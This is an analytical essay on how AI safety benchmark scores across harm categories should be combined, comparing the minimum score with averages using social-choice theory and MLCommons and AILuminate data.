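This comparison depends heavily on the assumption that all categories are equally severe. Suppose that an unsafe response on deception does four times as much harm as one in any other category. Deception is then a misuser's best option with either model, with an expected harm of 4 × 0.10 = 0.40 for A and 4 × 0.19 = 0.76 for B. A is therefore safer against this misuser, although B still has the higher minimum score. A becomes the safer model once deception is more than twice as severe as the other categories.

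The effort needed to cause harm also varies by category. Someone who gets a stranger's home address from a model can use it that afternoon, while someone who gets instructions for growing a pathogen still needs a laboratory. A rational misuser who weighs the expected harm against the effort of each attempt may therefore do best by targeting a category in which the model scores fairly well.

A misuser who can retry without penalty is also more likely to get an unsafe response from either model. If attempts are independent, ten attempts in the privacy category will produce at least one unsafe response 99% of the time with A and 89% of the time with B. A is still worse, but the gap shrinks from 18 percentage points on a single attempt to 10.

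The most doubtful premise is that misusers don't care which kind of harm they do. A man who wants his ex-partner's address won't write racist leaflets instead because the model won't reveal it. If each misuser has a fixed aim, the total harm is again a sum, with qₖ replaced by the share of misusers who want each kind of harm. The maximum describes misusers who are indifferent, such as a prankster who wants to embarrass the developer with any shocking answer, or a terrorist who would accept any of several weapons. It suits a list of closely related dangers better than a list that includes both copyright infringement and suicide.

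Most models serve both kinds of user. Suppose that a share m of prompts comes from misusers who go for the weakest category, that everyone else spreads their prompts evenly over the four categories, and that severity is 1 throughout. The expected harm per prompt is then:

- Model A: 0.15(1 − m) + 0.38m
- Model B: 0.19(1 − m) + 0.20m

A and B do equal harm when m is 2/11, or about 18%. A does less harm when m is below that, and B does less when it is above. If 5% of prompts come from misusers, the figures are about 0.16 for A and 0.19 for B.

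An 18% share of prompts from misusers would be very high for a public chatbot, but an unsafe response may do more harm when it goes to a misuser than to an ordinary user. If misusers send 1% of prompts, B becomes the safer model once an unsafe response to a misuser does about 22 times as much harm as one to an ordinary user. At 0.1%, the ratio must be about 222. Such ratios are plausible for weapons but hard to believe for insults. In either case, the right rating for a mixed population blends the average and the minimum, and the minimum alone is correct only when misusers cause nearly all the harm.

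### Failures that undermine other results

Gilda and Gilda's argument for the minimum doesn't depend on who uses the model. They call two dimensions of a test serial when a failure in one undermines the meaning of the other. For example, a coherent answer that states a falsehood is still wrong, and helpful advice on committing a crime is still unsafe. They call dimensions parallel when they fail independently, such as a model's English and its Spanish.

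Gilda and Gilda argue that if the dimensions are serial, the whole can't be more reliable than its least reliable part, so the minimum is the right default. Applying this argument to a safety test requires assuming that harm categories are serial.

Privacy and toxicity scores don't seem to depend on each other for their meaning. Suppose a model politely gives out somebody's address. The politeness doesn't excuse the leak, but a toxicity score of 0.95 still means that the model responded safely to 95% of the toxicity prompts. Nor does a rude answer make the model's protection of personal data worthless. The two failures may share a cause, since a trick that gets past the model's safety training could produce both, but a shared cause only makes the scores rise and fall together, without changing what either one means.

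Gilda and Gilda's own safety example sets safety as a whole against helpfulness, and doesn't bear on how to combine one harm with another.

Deception may be an exception. A very poor deception score might be a reason to distrust a model's other scores, because the model may behave well only when it detects a test. That would justify giving deception a special role, but not letting a poor copyright score set the rating in the same way.

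Even where everything does have to hold at once, the minimum is an odd summary. The chance that several things all go right is at most the chance of the least likely one, and usually it is lower. Suppose a user sends one prompt in each of the four categories and needs four safe responses. If failures are independent, the chance is the product of the four scores:

- Model A: 0.62 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.93 ≈ 0.49
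- Model B: 0.80 × 0.82 × 0.81 × 0.81 ≈ 0.43

Model A has the higher chance of all its responses being safe, although the minimum ranks B first. That chance equals the minimum only if the failures overlap completely, meaning that whenever any other response is unsafe, the one from the weakest category is unsafe too. Gilda and Gilda describe the minimum as the conservative end of a range of rules called ordered weighted averages. It is conservative as an average, but it is the most optimistic estimate possible of the chance that every response is safe.

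Their advice for parallel dimensions doesn't suit harm categories either. They recommend combining such scores probabilistically, so that separate pieces of evidence reinforce each other. The usual formula for independent evidence is 1 minus the product of the failure rates, which would give A a rating of 0.9999. That makes sense for four smoke alarms in one room, where any one is enough, but a good toxicity score doesn't make up for a bad privacy score.

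Gilda and Gilda prefer the minimum where safety is critical because overestimating a system's reliability does more harm than underestimating it. This is a good reason to give low ratings, but it is little help in deciding which model should come first. A tester could subtract 0.10 from every model's average and be just as cautious without changing the order.

### What developers would work on

Ratings may also influence what developers do. If developers work on whatever raises their rating, using the minimum would lead them to work on the weakest category, because the minimum rises only when that category improves. This is an argument for the minimum if the weakest category is where work is most needed.

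The last of these premises often fails, for the same reason as in Harsanyi's antibiotic example. Suppose A's developers have a spare month. They could work on privacy, where the problem is hard and the score would rise only from 0.62 to 0.63, or on deception, where they have found an easy fix that would raise the score from 0.90 to 0.99. With 1,000 prompts in each category, the privacy work would prevent 10 unsafe responses and the deception work would prevent 90. Only the privacy work would raise the minimum score. The category average would rise by 0.0025 with the privacy work and 0.0225 with the deception work, in proportion to the number of unsafe responses prevented.

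Averages have the opposite weakness because they let developers keep making easy improvements and put off the hard category. But those improvements are limited, since model A can gain at most 0.05 in toxicity, 0.10 in deception and 0.07 in bias, a total of 0.22, compared with 0.38 in privacy alone. Developers who want a much better average will eventually have to work on privacy. Under an average, unlike a minimum, they can stop before then and still advertise a good rating.

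Gilda and Gilda anticipate the complaint that a model can excel on nine of ten dimensions and get no credit for it. They answer that testers can choose a less strict rule, provided they say so. That is reasonable, but they are conceding the complaint for routine testing.

Developers may also have a reason to let a model's scores fall in its stronger categories. Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests, and relaxing it in a strong category could please customers without lowering the minimum score. Cheating may also be easier. A developer who trains a model on the test's own prompts would usually have to cover several categories to raise the average substantially, but only the worst category to raise the minimum, until another category becomes the worst.

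### Axioms for the minimum, leximin and the sum

Social-choice theorists study how to rank states of society by the well-being of their members. They start with conditions that a fair ranking should meet, called axioms, and prove which rules satisfy them. Their theorems also apply to safety ratings, with categories in place of people and scores in place of well-being.

Bosmans and Ooghe (2013), in *A characterization of maximin*, define the main conditions. Anonymity means that it doesn't matter who has which level of well-being, so a model's rating stays the same if its privacy and toxicity scores trade places. Under weak Pareto, a model ranks higher if it is better in every category. Under strong Pareto, it is enough to be better in one category and no worse in the others. Continuity rules out jumps, in which a vanishingly small change in a score reverses the ranking. (Harsanyi also accused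 maximin of violating continuity, but he meant that a tiny probability could determine the whole decision.)

The remaining condition is Hammond equity, named after the economist Peter Hammond. It applies when a change affects only two people, and the worse-off person gains while the better-off person loses but stays better off. Under this condition, the result must be judged at least as good as the original situation, however small the gain and however large the loss.

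| Condition | Minimum | Leximin | Category average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak Pareto | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strong Pareto | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hammond equity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Yes | No | Yes |

Rating models by their minimum score fails strong Pareto. Suppose one model scores 0.70, 0.70 and 0.90 in three categories, and another scores 0.70, 0.85 and 0.90. The second is better in one category and equal in the others, yet both have a minimum of 0.70. Sen notes this defect in maximin in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* and points out that leximin doesn't share it. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-lowest scores, 0.70 and 0.85, so the second model ranks higher.

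Leximin loses continuity in exchange. A model that scores 0.7001 in all three categories ranks above the second model under leximin, because its lowest score is 0.0001 higher. If it scored 0.70 in all three, it would rank below the second model, because its second-lowest score would be 0.70 against 0.85. Under the plain minimum, the two would then tie.

Bosmans and Ooghe report that Hammond proved in 1976 that leximin is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and Hammond equity. They also prove that the plain minimum is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, continuity, weak Pareto and Hammond equity. For anyone who accepts anonymity and Hammond equity, the main remaining choice is therefore whether to give up strong Pareto or continuity.

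D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, adapt a result by the mathematician John Milnor to show that four conditions together lead to the unweighted sum. The first three are anonymity, strong Pareto and independence of irrelevant alternatives (the ranking of two options depends only on those two). The fourth is that only gains and losses, not levels, can be compared between people. Replacing the fourth condition with a strict form of Hammond equity leads to leximin instead.

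They also show that a rule has little room for compromise if levels can be compared but gains can't. Suppose the rule meets the same three conditions and gives no influence to people unaffected by a choice. When two people's interests conflict and one of them is worse off either way, the rule must then always favour the worse-off person or always favour the better-off one. If the second possibility is ruled out, only leximin remains.

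The case for judging by the worst category therefore depends largely on whether Hammond equity is reasonable for harm categories. The condition is severe. If a model's privacy score rises from 0.60 to 0.61 while its toxicity score falls from 0.99 to 0.62, Hammond equity requires the new model to rank at least as high as the old one. Studies of inequality usually consider transfers in which the poorer person gains exactly what the richer one gives up. *Hammond's Equity Principle and the Measurement of Ordinal Inequalities* replaces these with Hammond's version, whose gains and losses can differ, for cases where only the order of the levels is meaningful.

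Sen uses the same distinction to defend such conditions. The objection that these conditions let a tiny gain outweigh a huge loss assumes that we can compare the sizes of gains and losses between people. If only levels are comparable, the objection doesn't apply. Category scores seem to allow the comparison, since 0.01 is less than 0.37, but they do so only if a point means the same in each category.

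Bosmans and Ooghe raise the further doubt that Hammond equity doesn't always reduce inequality. They compare four people at levels 10, 100, 1,000 and 1,000 with four at 11, 11, 1,000 and 1,000. Hammond equity favours the second group, but that group is more unequal by several standard measures, including the Gini index. Rejecting the condition for this reason doesn't undermine the minimum, because their proof also works with a weaker version that applies only when one person is worst off and all the others are equally well off. In that case, the change the condition favours does reduce inequality.

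Accepting the condition for two categories can also commit a tester to leximin for all categories. In *Equity in Two Person Situations*, Hammond (1979) proved that a society that applies leximin whenever a choice affects only two people must apply it to every choice, given independence of irrelevant alternatives and no restrictions on people's levels of well-being. Sen regards this step from two people to many as the least acceptable part of leximin. Suppose a model is scored in 12 categories, and its lowest score rises from 0.69 to 0.70 while the other 11 all fall from 0.99 to 0.71. The average drops from 0.965 to 0.709, but the model has improved under both leximin and the plain minimum.

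When comparing people, one can defend judging by the worst-off on the grounds that a gain for one person doesn't compensate another for a loss. This argument is weaker for harm categories, because the same user may send prompts about health, privacy and politics, and better answers on two of these can make up for a worse answer on the third. It is somewhat stronger where different failures hurt different people, such as suicidal users and the targets of hate speech. But the worst-off people may not be the ones affected by the lowest-scoring category, because the score doesn't measure how badly each failure hurts.

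Both lists of axioms include anonymity, which requires a model's rating to stay the same when its scores are swapped between categories. This may be the hardest condition to accept for harm categories. AILuminate's hazards include child sexual exploitation and intellectual property, and few buyers would agree that a model scoring 0.99 on child sexual exploitation and 0.70 on intellectual property should get the same rating as a model with those scores reversed. A tester who rejects anonymity can give the categories unequal weights in a sum. A plain minimum has no weights, so the tester would have to rescale the scores until 0.70 meant the same level of safety in both categories.

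## Whether scores for different harms can be compared

A model has a worst category only if its scores in different categories can be compared. If the privacy and deception scales were unrelated, a lower number for privacy would not mean that A did worse on privacy than on deception, because comparing the two scores would be like comparing a room's temperature with its width.

Social-choice theorists have the same problem with people's well-being, which has no natural scale. They ask which changes to the numbers a ranking should be required to ignore. *On Weights and Measures* (Sen, 1977) explains that these requirements limit the information a ranking can use, because a ranking that must stay the same when some feature of the numbers changes can't depend on that feature. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) surveys the requirements and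 their consequences. It also notes that the theory can be read as a method for making decisions with several objectives, so the theory carries over easily to harm categories.

### Changes of scale that leave a ranking alone

Suppose a tester draws prompts at random in pairs and counts a pair as unsafe only when both responses are unsafe. This squares the unsafe rate in every category, so A's rate on privacy falls from 38% to about 14%. All the safety scores go up but stay in the same order, because the same increasing formula applies to all of them.

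Another tester keeps the original scores, decides that the privacy prompts were unusually hard, and adds 0.20 to every model's privacy score.

| | Average, A | Average, B | Minimum, A | Minimum, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Unsafe rates squared in all categories | 0.960 | 0.964 | 0.856 | 0.960 |
| 0.20 added to privacy only | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

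Squaring the unsafe rates keeps B ahead on the minimum and also puts it ahead on the average. A's lead on toxicity shrinks from 0.13 to 0.03, and its other leads shrink similarly, while its deficit on privacy only falls from 0.18 to 0.10. Adding 0.20 to both models' privacy scores leaves A's lead on the average at 0.04 but gives A the higher minimum, because B's worst categories are now deception and bias, which the correction didn't change.

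In general, these changes never alter the ranking:

- by the minimum: replace every sₖ with f(sₖ), where f is any increasing function and is the same for all categories
- by the sum: replace every sₖ with aₖ + b·sₖ, where each category can have its own constant aₖ but all share the same positive multiplier b

Taking the minimum score requires comparable levels, meaning that testers can tell which of two scores in different categories is safer. Adding the scores requires comparable units, so that testers can tell which of two gains in different categories is larger.

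Milnor's result singles out the sum because it allows a separate constant for each category, and d'Aspremont and Gevers give his short proof. For example, one model might score 0.50 and 0.90 and another 0.60 and 0.80, which gives them the same total. Subtracting 0.50 from both models' first scores and 0.80 from both models' second scores leaves the first model with 0 and 0.10 and the second with 0.10 and 0. These are the same scores in a different order, so by anonymity the models must tie. Longer lists may need several rounds of sorting and subtracting, but two models with equal totals always tie.

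Testers who can compare levels of harm but not units have a little more choice. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, reports that a rule that treats everyone alike must then go by one fixed position in the order from worst-off to best-off, such as the lowest, the second-lowest or the highest. Singling out the lowest requires the further, mild condition that the worse-off count for at least as much as the better-off. Without that condition, a tester could also rate models by their middle category.

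If scores in different harm categories can't be compared at all, few ranking rules are possible. D'Aspremont and Gevers derive a version of Arrow's impossibility theorem in which the ranking has to follow a single category whenever two models differ in it. The theorem assumes that the rule works for any set of scores, ranks a model higher if it does better in every category, and ranks two models using only their own scores. Someone who thinks harm scores are entirely incomparable therefore has a reason to reject both the average and the minimum, and to publish the scores separately.

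These results concern changes in how testers record safety. Nebel, of Princeton University, distinguishes real changes in well-being from changes in the unit of measurement, and the same distinction matters here. If developers actually made every model 0.20 safer on privacy, a new ranking by minimum score would not be a flaw in the rule.

### Unsafe rates in MLCommons v0.5

The reference rates in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* show how much the choice of scale can matter. High risk, the worst grade, begins at four times the reference rate.

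| Hazard | Reference model's unsafe rate | Rate at which high risk begins |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate weapons | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Violent crimes | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Non-violent crimes | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Hate | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Sex-related crimes | 3.0% | 12.0% |

Imagine a model that responds unsafely to 2.0% of the prompts on sex-related crimes and 1.2% of those on weapons. By raw rate, sex-related crimes are its worst category. Relative to the reference, it is at two-thirds of the usual rate on sex-related crimes and at four times the usual rate on weapons, which is the High grade. (Four times is also where the band below ends, so the model is right on the line.)

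The choice of scale can also change which of two models is rated safer. Suppose a second model has unsafe rates of 4.5% on sex-related crimes and 0.3% on weapons. Its highest raw rate is more than twice the first model's, but its worst result relative to the reference is only 1.5 times the reference rate, compared with 4 times for the first model. The two scales therefore rank the models in opposite order, even though both ratings use the worst category.

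The reference rate is ten times as high for sex-related crimes as for weapons. The models may be less safe on sex-related crimes, the prompts may be harder, or the judge may raise more false alarms. Human annotators checked 660 responses that LlamaGuard had flagged as unsafe and agreed with the flag on only 358 (54%). The team didn't work out the judge's accuracy for each hazard because the sample was too small, so nobody can tell how much of the tenfold gap comes from the judge.

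The mix of imagined users also differs between hazards. Malicious users account for 97% of the hate prompts but only 65% of those on child sexual exploitation. Suppose a model responds unsafely to 0.5% of typical users' prompts and 2% of malicious users' prompts for every hazard. Its unsafe rate would be about 2.0% on hate and 1.5% on child sexual exploitation, so hate would look worse even though the model treats the two hazards the same way.

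### Ways of putting scores on one scale

Grading against a reference model makes scores for different harms easier to compare. Hard prompts and a judge that flags responses too readily raise the unsafe rates of both the reference model and the tested model, so the ratio partly cancels out their effects. The method assumes that the reference model is equally safe in every category, so that matching it represents the same level of safety in each.

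It is hard to believe that v0.5's grades are comparable across hazards. MLCommons calls child abuse material an extremely harmful hazard, yet v0.5 sets a more lenient standard for child sexual exploitation than for non-violent crimes. High risk begins at 3.6% unsafe responses for child sexual exploitation and at 2.8% for non-violent crimes, because the reference model happened to do worse on child sexual exploitation.

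Using a different reference model can also change which category is worst. If the reference rate for weapons had been above 1.8%, the imaginary model's worst category would have been sex-related crimes by either measure. When the reference rate is small, a few responses can also change the ratio substantially. A rate of 0.3% is about seven unsafe responses to 2,290 prompts, and four more from the reference model would have cut the imaginary model's ratio on weapons from 4 to about 2.5.

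Testers can standardise scores over all the tested models instead of relying on one reference. For each category, they subtract the models' mean score and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. A model with a result of −1 is one standard deviation below the average. Comparing the results across categories assumes that the average model is equally safe in every category and that a typical gap between models matters equally in each. A related method sets the lowest score in each category to 0 and the highest to 1.

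Both methods make a model's rating depend on which other models are in the test. D'Aspremont and Gevers repeat Arrow's objection to adding up scores on the 0-to-1 scale, which is that a new option everyone ranks last can change the order at the top. The minimum has the same problem. Suppose a test compares A, B and a third model, C, on privacy and toxicity only, and C scores 0.50 and 0.70. Model D then joins the test with scores of 0.20 and 0.69, worse than all the others in both categories.

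| Lowest adjusted score | A | B | Higher minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations from the mean, without D | −0.16 | −0.03 | B |
| Standard deviations from the mean, with D | 0.41 | 0.28 | A |
| 0-to-1 scale, without D | 0.40 | 0.48 | B |
| 0-to-1 scale, with D | 0.70 | 0.50 | A |

D does so badly on privacy that A's 0.62 now looks fairly good by comparison. D's presence therefore determines whether A or B ranks first, even though neither has changed and no buyer would choose D.

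Percentile ranks replace a model's score in each category with the share of other models it beats, which discards the sizes of the gaps between scores. Comparing these ranks across categories assumes that the same rank means the same level of safety in each. Suppose ten models score between 0.990 and 0.999 on weapons. The model at 0.990 ranks last, so weapons is its worst category, even if it scores 0.60 on privacy and ranks in the middle there. The worst-category rating, which is meant to be cautious, would then direct attention to weapons, where the model hardly ever fails.

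Roberts offers a limited defence of using ranks to add up gains when only the order of the options is known. Without other information, any gap between neighbouring options is as likely as any other to be the larger, so it is reasonable to guess that the gaps are equal. This defence applies less to safety testers because they have the actual scores.

All three methods have a deeper fault in that they don't separate the difficulty of the prompts from the danger of the models. A low score in one category may mean that its prompts are hard or that the models are dangerous there, and the models' results alone aren't enough to tell which. If every model responded unsafely to a third of the suicide prompts, all three methods would treat that rate as normal.

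Severity weights add a judgement about how dangerous each harm is, which the test results don't provide. The worst category is then the one with the highest severity times unsafe rate, as in the formula for misusers. For the model with unsafe rates of 2.0% for sex-related crimes and 1.2% for weapons, weapons become the worst category if an unsafe response about them does more than 1.67 times as much harm as one about sex-related crimes. Hard prompts still raise the unsafe rate, so testers have to correct for them separately, but with severity weights a failure at least doesn't count as harmless just because it is common.

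The weights have to come from people or a model. Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *Risk and Response in Large Language Models*, studied a model that Anthropic had trained to score how harmless a chatbot's replies are. Among successful attacks, it rated "information hazards", such as leaks of private data, as less harmful than malicious uses or hateful content. The researchers then trained their own model to imitate those scores, applied it to 667 prompts from another safety test, and found the same result.

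Leaks may really have done less harm in those conversations, and there were far fewer of them to study. But testers who took their severity weights from a scorer like this would give privacy a low weight without having decided to. Privacy would then be less likely to have the lowest score.

Levels set by experts come closest to what the minimum requires. Experts describe what counts as low, medium or high risk in each category, as OpenAI did for its tracked capabilities, and testers compare only the levels. The experts must make sure that high means the same in every category, but they don't have to say how much worse high is than medium. The cut-offs they choose can determine which category is worst. If high risk begins at 1% for weapons and 5% for sex-related crimes, the imaginary model is high risk only on weapons. If it begins at 2% for both, the model is high risk only on sex-related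 crimes.

The MLCommons team found that there is little evidence for setting such cut-offs. They also have to suit the particular prompts, since an unsafe rate of 1% is more alarming when the prompts are easy. Still, experts can take difficulty and danger into account separately and explain their reasons, which isn't possible with a standard deviation. The cut-offs they set also don't change when somebody adds a bad model to the test. Roberts similarly points out that, without an independent standard, comparing people's well-being can't show whether all of them are poor or all are rich.

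### Averages need comparable units

Supporters of the minimum can correctly reply that averages have a scale problem too. Suppose an unsafe response on privacy does twice as much harm as one in any other category. With privacy counted twice, A's unsafe rates add up to 0.98 and B's to 0.96, so B is now slightly safer on the weighted average. The order changes once a privacy failure does about 1.89 times as much harm as the others.

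Averaging scores and taking the minimum require different information. To use an average, a tester only needs to know how much a gain of 0.01 in privacy is worth compared with a gain of 0.01 in toxicity. To use the minimum, the tester instead needs to know which privacy score is as safe as a given toxicity score, such as 0.95.

Ranking models by their average score has an advantage over ranking them by their minimum when some prompts are harder than others. If hard privacy prompts lower every model's privacy score by the same amount, the ranking by average stays the same, but the ranking by minimum may change. In practice the advantage is smaller, because hard prompts don't affect all models equally. For example, a model that refuses every question about a named person won't lose points, however deceptively the questions are worded.

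*Interpersonal level comparability implies comparability of utility differences* argues that, contrary to the usual view, people who can compare levels of utility can also compare gains, under very general conditions. Something similar seems true of harm scores. Suppose experts judge that 0.60 on privacy is as safe as 0.90 on toxicity, and that 0.70 on privacy is as safe as 0.95 on toxicity. Those gains of 0.10 on privacy and 0.05 on toxicity are then equal, because both take a model between the same two levels of safety. Experts who could match scores all the way up the scale would therefore also have the exchange rates for a weighted sum. They couldn't work out which scores match from the exchange rates alone, so on this argument using the minimum requires more knowledge of how harms compare than using the average does.

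Neither the worst-category rule nor the average needs perfect comparisons between harms. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, studied cases between full comparability and none. Roberts quotes Sen's example that one can accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, without being able to measure anyone's happiness precisely. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, develops approximate versions of egalitarian and utilitarian rankings and finds that even very weak assumptions about comparability can narrow the options a good deal.

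Testers can rank A and B by average or by minimum without knowing the exact scale, as long as they are confident that the limit for that ranking holds. A has the better average if a privacy failure does less than 1.89 times as much harm as any other failure. B has the higher minimum if the correction for hard privacy prompts is below 0.19.

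## What happens when categories are split or merged

Even if testers could put every harm on the same scale, a model's lowest category score would still depend on how they divided harms into categories, because a safe answer can offset an unsafe one only within the same category.

### The basic result

Suppose a tester merges two categories with n₁ and n₂ prompts and scores s₁ and s₂. The merged category's score is its share of safe responses:

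s = (n₁s₁ + n₂s₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

Merging two categories with scores s₁ and s₂ gives a category whose score is a weighted mean of the two, so it can't be lower than the smaller one. Every other category keeps its score. Merging can therefore only raise a model's minimum score or leave it unchanged. Splitting a category reverses the operation, so it can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged.

Suppose model A scores 0.62 on privacy, which *AILuminate* defines to include both home addresses and bank details. Half of A's privacy prompts ask for addresses, and it scores 0.90 on those. The other half ask for bank details, and it scores 0.34. If the tester splits privacy into these two categories, A's rating falls from 0.62 to 0.34, although no response has changed.

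Merging all the categories into one turns the minimum into the pooled rate, which is 0.85 for A if every category has the same number of prompts. Giving every prompt its own category reduces the minimum to 0 for any model with at least one unsafe response. Every other way of dividing the same prompts gives a minimum between these two, so testers who agree to use the minimum can still give the same model very different scores if they choose different categories.

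The result depends on averaging the scores within the merged category. If the tester instead gave the merged category the lower of its two scores, merging would preserve the lowest score overall, so the model's rating would depend only on the finest categories.

### When merging makes a rating worse

The proof also assumes that merging categories doesn't change the standard that scores are measured against. The result still holds when scores are relative to a single reference model. If the tested model's unsafe rates in two categories of equal size are u₁ and u₂, and the reference model's are r₁ and r₂ (both above zero), the merged ratio is (u₁ + u₂)/(r₁ + r₂), which always lies between u₁/r₁ and u₂/r₂.

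But both MLCommons tests use several reference models and take the worst of them in each category. That can reverse the result, as it does here with two equal categories:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model X | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| Reference model Y | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Yardstick (the worse of X and Y) | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Tested model | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Tested model relative to the yardstick | 1 times | 1 times | 2 times |

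Reference models X and Y are weak in different categories. While the categories are separate, X's weak result is the yardstick in one and Y's is the yardstick in the other. After the merger, each reference model's good result offsets its bad one, and the yardstick halves. On the v0.5 scale, the tested model would go from moderate to moderate-high risk.

With k reference models, merging categories can multiply a model's worst ratio by at most k. Each category's yardstick is the highest reference rate, which is at most the sum of the reference models' rates. After merging, those rates therefore add up to at least the average of the old yardsticks. The new yardstick is the highest of the k merged rates, so it is at least 1/k of their sum and therefore at least 1/k of that average. The limit is three for v0.5 and two for AILuminate.

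Merging all seven hazards in v0.5 would probably have changed the reference rate very little. Weighting the seven reference rates by their numbers of prompts gives 1.16%, and *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* lists an overall reference rate of 1.2%.

*AILuminate* sets a separate yardstick for each hazard and another for the overall score, so a system's overall grade can be worse than all of its hazard grades. Suppose one reference system responds unsafely to 2% of the prompts on six hazards and to none on the other six, and a second reference system does the reverse. A system that responds unsafely to 2% of the prompts on all 12 hazards would match the yardstick on each and get 12 grades of Good. Its overall rate would be twice the overall yardstick of 1%, so its overall grade would be Fair.

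Ranks can go wrong in the same way. Suppose one model scores 1.00 in the first category and 0.60 in the second, another scores the reverse, and a third scores 0.70 in both. The third model ranks second in each category but last once the tester merges them.

Overlapping categories are another exception, because merging them can produce a score below that of either one. The v0.5 team wrote each prompt to fit a single hazard, but it was considering a tagging system that would let a prompt belong to several. If two categories have 100 prompts each and share 50 of them, a model that answers only the shared prompts safely scores 0.50 in each. The merged category has 150 prompts, and the model answers 50 of them safely, so it scores 0.33.

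### Duplicate categories and prompt counts

Averages also depend on the taxonomy, but in a different way. The table shows models A and B when a tester lists privacy twice under two names and when the tester splits it into the two halves described above. Each original category has the same number of prompts, and B scores 0.80 on both halves of privacy.

| | Minimum, A | Minimum, B | Category average, A | Category average, B | Pooled rate, A | Pooled rate, B |
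|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four categories | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.850 | 0.810 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Privacy listed twice | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.804 | 0.808 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Privacy split in half | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.804 | 0.808 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

An exact duplicate leaves the minimum unchanged, since the second 0.62 is no lower than the first. It changes the category average because privacy's weight rises from a quarter to two-fifths, which puts B ahead. Splitting privacy has the same effect on the average as duplicating it, because the two halves still average 0.62. A tester who wanted to help A could instead widen A's lead by listing toxicity twice.

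Duplicates like this could easily happen by accident. The v0.5 team compared its taxonomy with 17 others and found names such as "hateful content", "derogatory" and "identity attacks" used for much the same thing. Someone who built a test by combining several lists might include hate two or three times, which would give it extra weight in the category average but have little effect on the minimum.

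The pooled rate in the table stays the same, because new labels don't change the total number of safe responses. It does depend on how many prompts each category has, and hate has 63% of the prompts in v0.5. The team started from 725 short phrases, such as "make a bomb", and fitted them into 32 sentence templates. Hate and child sexual exploitation had 100 phrases each, but adding the names of protected groups brought hate to 27,250 prompts, compared with 2,050 for child sexual exploitation. With 2,050 prompts, hate's share would have been about 11%.

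A model that responded unsafely to 10% of the hate prompts and 1% of the others would have a pooled unsafe rate of 6.7% with the actual prompts and 2.0% with the smaller set. Its minimum score would be 0.90 in both cases.

Writing the same number of prompts for every category prevents this, but it makes the pooled rate depend on the taxonomy again. *AILuminate* has 1,000 prompts for each of its 12 hazards. The v0.5 taxonomy listed elections as a separate hazard, although v0.5 didn't test it. AILuminate combines elections with financial, health and legal matters under specialised advice. With their own 1,000 prompts, elections would have had 7.7% of the weight in the pooled rate. In the merged hazard, they have 2.1% if its prompts are divided equally among the four kinds of advice.

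A system that responded unsafely to 40% of the election prompts, and to none about money, health or law, would then have an unsafe rate of 10% on specialised advice. (The change wasn't purely a merger. The earlier definition concerned false information about voting, whereas AILuminate requires a disclaimer or, for elections, accepts a link to an authoritative source, and doesn't check the advice for accuracy.)

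### How much taxonomies differ

Test developers divide up harm in very different ways. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) covers six areas. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) draws on company policies and on regulations from the EU, the US and China to identify 314 types of risk, arranged in four nested levels.

| Test or taxonomy | Number of categories | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
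| MLCommons v0.5 | 7 | Violent, non-violent and sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm |
| *AILuminate* | 12, in three groups | The same seven, plus privacy, defamation, intellectual property, sexual content and specialised advice |
| Stanford CRFM's HELM Safety | 6 | Violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment, deception |
| TrustLLM | 6 | Truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics |
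| DecodingTrust | 8 | Toxicity, stereotypes, privacy, fairness, machine ethics, three kinds of robustness |
| *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* | 4 at the top level, 314 at the bottom | Risks named in regulations and company policies |

A poor privacy score could set Model A's rating under AILuminate, TrustLLM or DecodingTrust, but not under v0.5 or HELM Safety, which have no privacy category. Most of AILuminate's hazards would presumably fall within TrustLLM's single safety dimension, so a model that was bad only on weapons could get a low minimum under AILuminate and a respectable one under TrustLLM.

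The v0.5 team's comparison includes some very broad categories. SafetyBench, for instance, has an "illegal activities" category that covers five of v0.5's seven hazards: the three kinds of crime, child sexual exploitation and weapons. A hypothetical model with the v0.5 reference rates on every hazard would do worst on sex-related crimes, with 3.0% unsafe responses. If a tester merged the five hazards, their combined rate would be 0.9%, and the worst category would become hate at 1.3%. The minimum score would rise from 0.970 to 0.987, and the rating would no longer show the problem with sex-related crimes. The team also complains that broad categories make results hard to interpret.

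Nested taxonomies let researchers compare scores for the same responses at different levels of detail. AIR-Bench, for example, tests models against the AIR 2024 taxonomy. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, lists these top-level scores for GPT-5, a model from August 2025: 0.98 on system and operational risks, 0.83 on content safety, 0.95 on societal risks and 0.95 on legal and rights-related risks.

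These four scores average 0.93, which would be GPT-5's rating if the whole test were a single category. With four categories, its rating is the minimum, 0.83. Merging content safety with system and operational risks, weighted equally, would raise it to about 0.91. At the three finer levels, the minimum would be 0.83 or lower, provided each broad score is an average of the narrower ones.

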